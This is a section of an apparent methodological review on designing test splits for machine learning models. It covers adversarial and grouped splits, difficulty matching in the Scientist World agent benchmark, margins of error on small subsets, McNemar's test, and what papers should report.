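Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, tested both kinds of split on another task, dividing words into meaningful parts ("avocados" into "avocado" and "s"). They used 19 languages and four models. For each language, they set aside between 10% and 50% of the words as new data, either at random or adversarially. They then split the remaining words both ways, trained the models and checked how well the test score predicted the F1 on the new words.

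When the new words were a random sample, random splits predicted the average F1 to two decimal places for all four models, while adversarial splits gave estimates that were 0.03 to 0.08 too low. When the new words were adversarial, the estimates from random splits were 0.15 too high on average, and those from adversarial splits were 0.09 too high. The random splits' accuracy in the first case was almost guaranteed, since a random sample of a collection has the same statistics as the rest of it. All the new words came from the original datasets, so the experiment could not include the kind of shift that Søgaard and colleagues studied.

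Liu and Dorr also found that random splits were slightly better at predicting how the models would rank on the new words. The ranking stayed the same in 91.5% of cases with random splits and 90.3% with adversarial ones. When the new words were adversarial, the figures were 78.7% and 75.8%. This is weak evidence for random splits in general, because the best model was about 0.12 ahead of the next and so was unlikely to lose first place, and because Liu and Dorr counted the two most common rankings as the same.

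The right split depends on the application. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, illustrates this with the example of two people who have the same records of financial transactions. Alice looks for fraud among past transactions, so a random split matches her task. Bob wants to block fraud as it happens, so he should train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. If they swapped splits, Bob would overestimate how well his model will work and Alice would underestimate hers.

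The choice of split also affects which model wins. On two datasets that called for a grouped split, the rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between model rankings under random and grouped splits were only 0.49 and 0.60. If there are no ties, about a quarter of model pairs changed order on the first dataset and a fifth on the second.

A single split can give an unrepresentative result, even if it suits the application. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compared random splits with splits by date for three click-prediction models. For one start date, AUC was about 0.014 higher on the random split than on the nearest later data, but for another the difference was less than 0.001. A team that had tried only the second date might have concluded that random splits were harmless.

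The best option is to collect a separate test set from the place where people will use the model, and preferably several, as Søgaard and colleagues recommend. If that is impossible, designers can imitate the expected change, for example by holding out later dates or whole hospitals. An adversarial split is a useful stress test when nobody knows what will change, but designers should not read its score as a forecast.

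### Matching the difficulty of two test sets

A model may do worse on a second test set because the cue has stopped working or because the items are harder. Suppose its accuracies are a and b on the first set, and a′ and b′ on the second. Its score then drops by

(w₁ − w₂)(a − b) + w₂(a − a′) + (1 − w₂)(b − b′).

The part with (w₁ − w₂) comes from the changed mix of items, and the rest comes from the change in difficulty. When w goes from 0.9 to 0.5, model A's score drops by 18 points, from 0.905 to 0.725. If the items are also harder, so that A's accuracies are 0.90 and 0.45, its score drops by 23 points, to 0.675. The harder items account for five of those points, but a paper that reports only the two totals might attribute all 23 to a shortcut.

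Some splits are so hard that they leave little room to tell a better model from a worse one. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) describes a way of splitting hate-speech datasets so that the training set underrepresents certain kinds of posts, identified from a model's internal representations. On a Reddit dataset, F1 for the hateful class mostly fell to between 0 and 0.25 for all four models. In some cases, models did worse than random guessing because they had stopped predicting one of the classes. These results show that the models fail on unfamiliar posts, but not that they had relied on a shortcut.

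The same problem arises in tests for AI research agents. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) presents Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 research tasks that AI agents built from published papers. Other agents try to improve on each paper's method and can measure their progress on a visible test as they work. A hidden test, run only at the end, is meant to detect whether they have overfitted the visible one.

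Lu and colleagues tell the agents that build these tests to make both about equally hard. If the hidden test is much harder, every method will do worse on it, and the drop says nothing about overfitting. If it is much easier, every method may score near the maximum. The instructions are roughly:

1. Use similar amounts of data, the same scoring rules and similar numbers of items in both tests.
2. If the hidden test deliberately contains unfamiliar or harder items, keep the difference moderate.
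3. Run the paper's own method on both tests before fixing the split.
4. If it does well on the visible test and collapses on the hidden one, design a new split.

This is sensible advice for detecting overfitting, but step 4 is risky if the paper's method uses a shortcut. Its sharp drop on the hidden test might then reflect a real flaw in the method, and the designer would discard the split that revealed it. A better reference is a group of people, or a model trained on balanced data, because neither has learned the shortcut from the benchmark's training set. If the reference does equally well on both tests and the paper's method does much worse on the hidden one, the designer should keep the split.

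A hidden test that is as hard as the visible one can also miss shortcuts. In one Scientist World task, the designer split the images in each class by position, with even positions in the visible test and odd positions in the hidden test. The two tests are equally hard, but any cue in the images probably occurs in both. The designer noted that holding out whole classes would give a stronger signal but would need a larger dataset.

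Lu and colleagues report that gains on the visible tests turned into losses on the hidden ones in 8% of runs that started from the paper's method and 5% of runs that started from scratch. These figures suggest that the agents rarely overfitted the visible items. They are weaker evidence about shortcuts, since many hidden tests may share their cues with the visible ones.

### How precise a small subset is

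Rare and cue-conflicting subsets are small, so their scores are less precise. For an accuracy p measured on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

At an accuracy of 50%, the margin is 0.9 points on GQA's main test set, which has 12,578 questions, and 3.0 points on the 1,063 rare questions in GQA-OOD. The true margin for the rare questions is slightly larger because they cover only 330 images. If the correlation between questions about the same image is 0.1, the earlier formula for grouped items gives about 3.3 points. The gap between common and rare accuracy is less precise than either accuracy, with a margin of about 3.8 points even without that correction.

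Many differences between models are smaller than this. LXMERT and another network, MMN, both score 59.6% on GQA. On the rare questions, LXMERT gets 49.8% and MMN 48.0%, a difference of about 19 questions. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that MMN has more trouble with rare answers.

Because both models answered the same questions, the appropriate test is McNemar's, which Gorman and Bedrick used for their taggers. It excludes the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If the models are equally good, each should be right on about half of the rest. Suppose that LXMERT alone was right on 109 questions and MMN alone on 90. The difference of 19 is then 1.35 standard deviations from zero, which could easily be chance. If the counts were 40 and 21, the same difference would be 2.4 standard deviations, which would be fairly strong evidence of a real difference. We can't tell from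 the published accuracies which case is closer to the truth, so a paper should give these counts or release the individual answers.

Small test sets also exaggerate the gains that do reach significance, as Dhar and colleagues note in their review. If two models disagree on 199 of the 1,063 questions, the measured gain must be at least 2.6 points to be significant at the 5% level. A method that is really 1 point better can reach significance only if chance makes its measured gain more than double its true gain.

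A designer can use the same formula to plan a test set. When the cue is right 90% of the time, a random test set of 1,000 items contains about 100 cue-conflicting ones, so the margin for b is almost 10 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 1,070 cue-conflicting items, which requires a random test set of about 10,700. It usually takes less work to select or write extra cue-conflicting items and report their score separately.

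Adding test items does not remove the variation between training runs. UpDn's accuracy on the rare questions had a standard deviation of 0.9 points across random seeds, so a comparison based on one run of each model can be off by a point or more because of the seeds alone.

### Comparing the splits

| Test design | What a gain shows | What it can hide | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Better results on data collected the same way | Use of any cue that the training and test sets share | Very little |
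| Grouped split | Better transfer to new pages, patients or datasets | Cues that occur in every group | Fewer independent test cases and uneven label shares |
| Split by cue and label, as in VQA-CP | Less reliance on the training cue | Guessing the opposite, or use of another cue | The designer must know the cue |
| Rare or cue-conflicting subset | Better accuracy where the usual answer is wrong | Losses on common items, and the effect of wrong labels | Wide margins of error |
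| Matched, balanced and reversed sets | Whether the model follows, ignores or inverts a cue | Use of any other cue | Many edited items, and a known cue |
| Paired items, scored as pairs | Better use of the part that differs within a pair | Cues in the relation between two inputs | Skilled writing and checking |
| Filtered test set | Better accuracy on items that the filtering models could not predict | Wrong labels, reversed cues and a bias against the filtering models | Many lost items, and a check of the remaining labels |
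| Separately collected test set | Better results on that source or period | Cues that the new source shares with the old one | New data and new labels |

These designs work best in combination. For example, if a method does better on both a random test set and a set of paired items, the gain probably doesn't come from relying less on a cue or from guessing the opposite of what the cue indicates. If the method does better on only one, interpreting the gain requires the separate accuracies a and b.

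### What a paper should report

Only 24 of the 257 papers on evaluation that Dhar and colleagues reviewed dealt with reporting, although a bare score can conceal how much tuning went into it and which items a model fails. A paper that reports a gain should include:

- how the designers assigned items to each set, which origins they kept together, and the label shares in each set
- accuracy on cue-consistent and cue-conflicting items for the same trained model, with the number of items of each kind
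- the scores of a partial-input classifier and, on a shifted split, of a program that guesses the opposite of the training pattern
- which items the researchers used to choose settings and checkpoints, and how many settings they tried for the new method and for the baseline
- the margin of error, the variation between training runs, and the number of items that only one of the two models got right
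- the score of people, or of another reference that does not use the cue, on each subset
- for a filtered benchmark, the same comparison after deleting equally many items at random, as Brown and colleagues did for VSI-Bench
- the model's answer to every test item, so that others can regroup the items when someone finds a new cue
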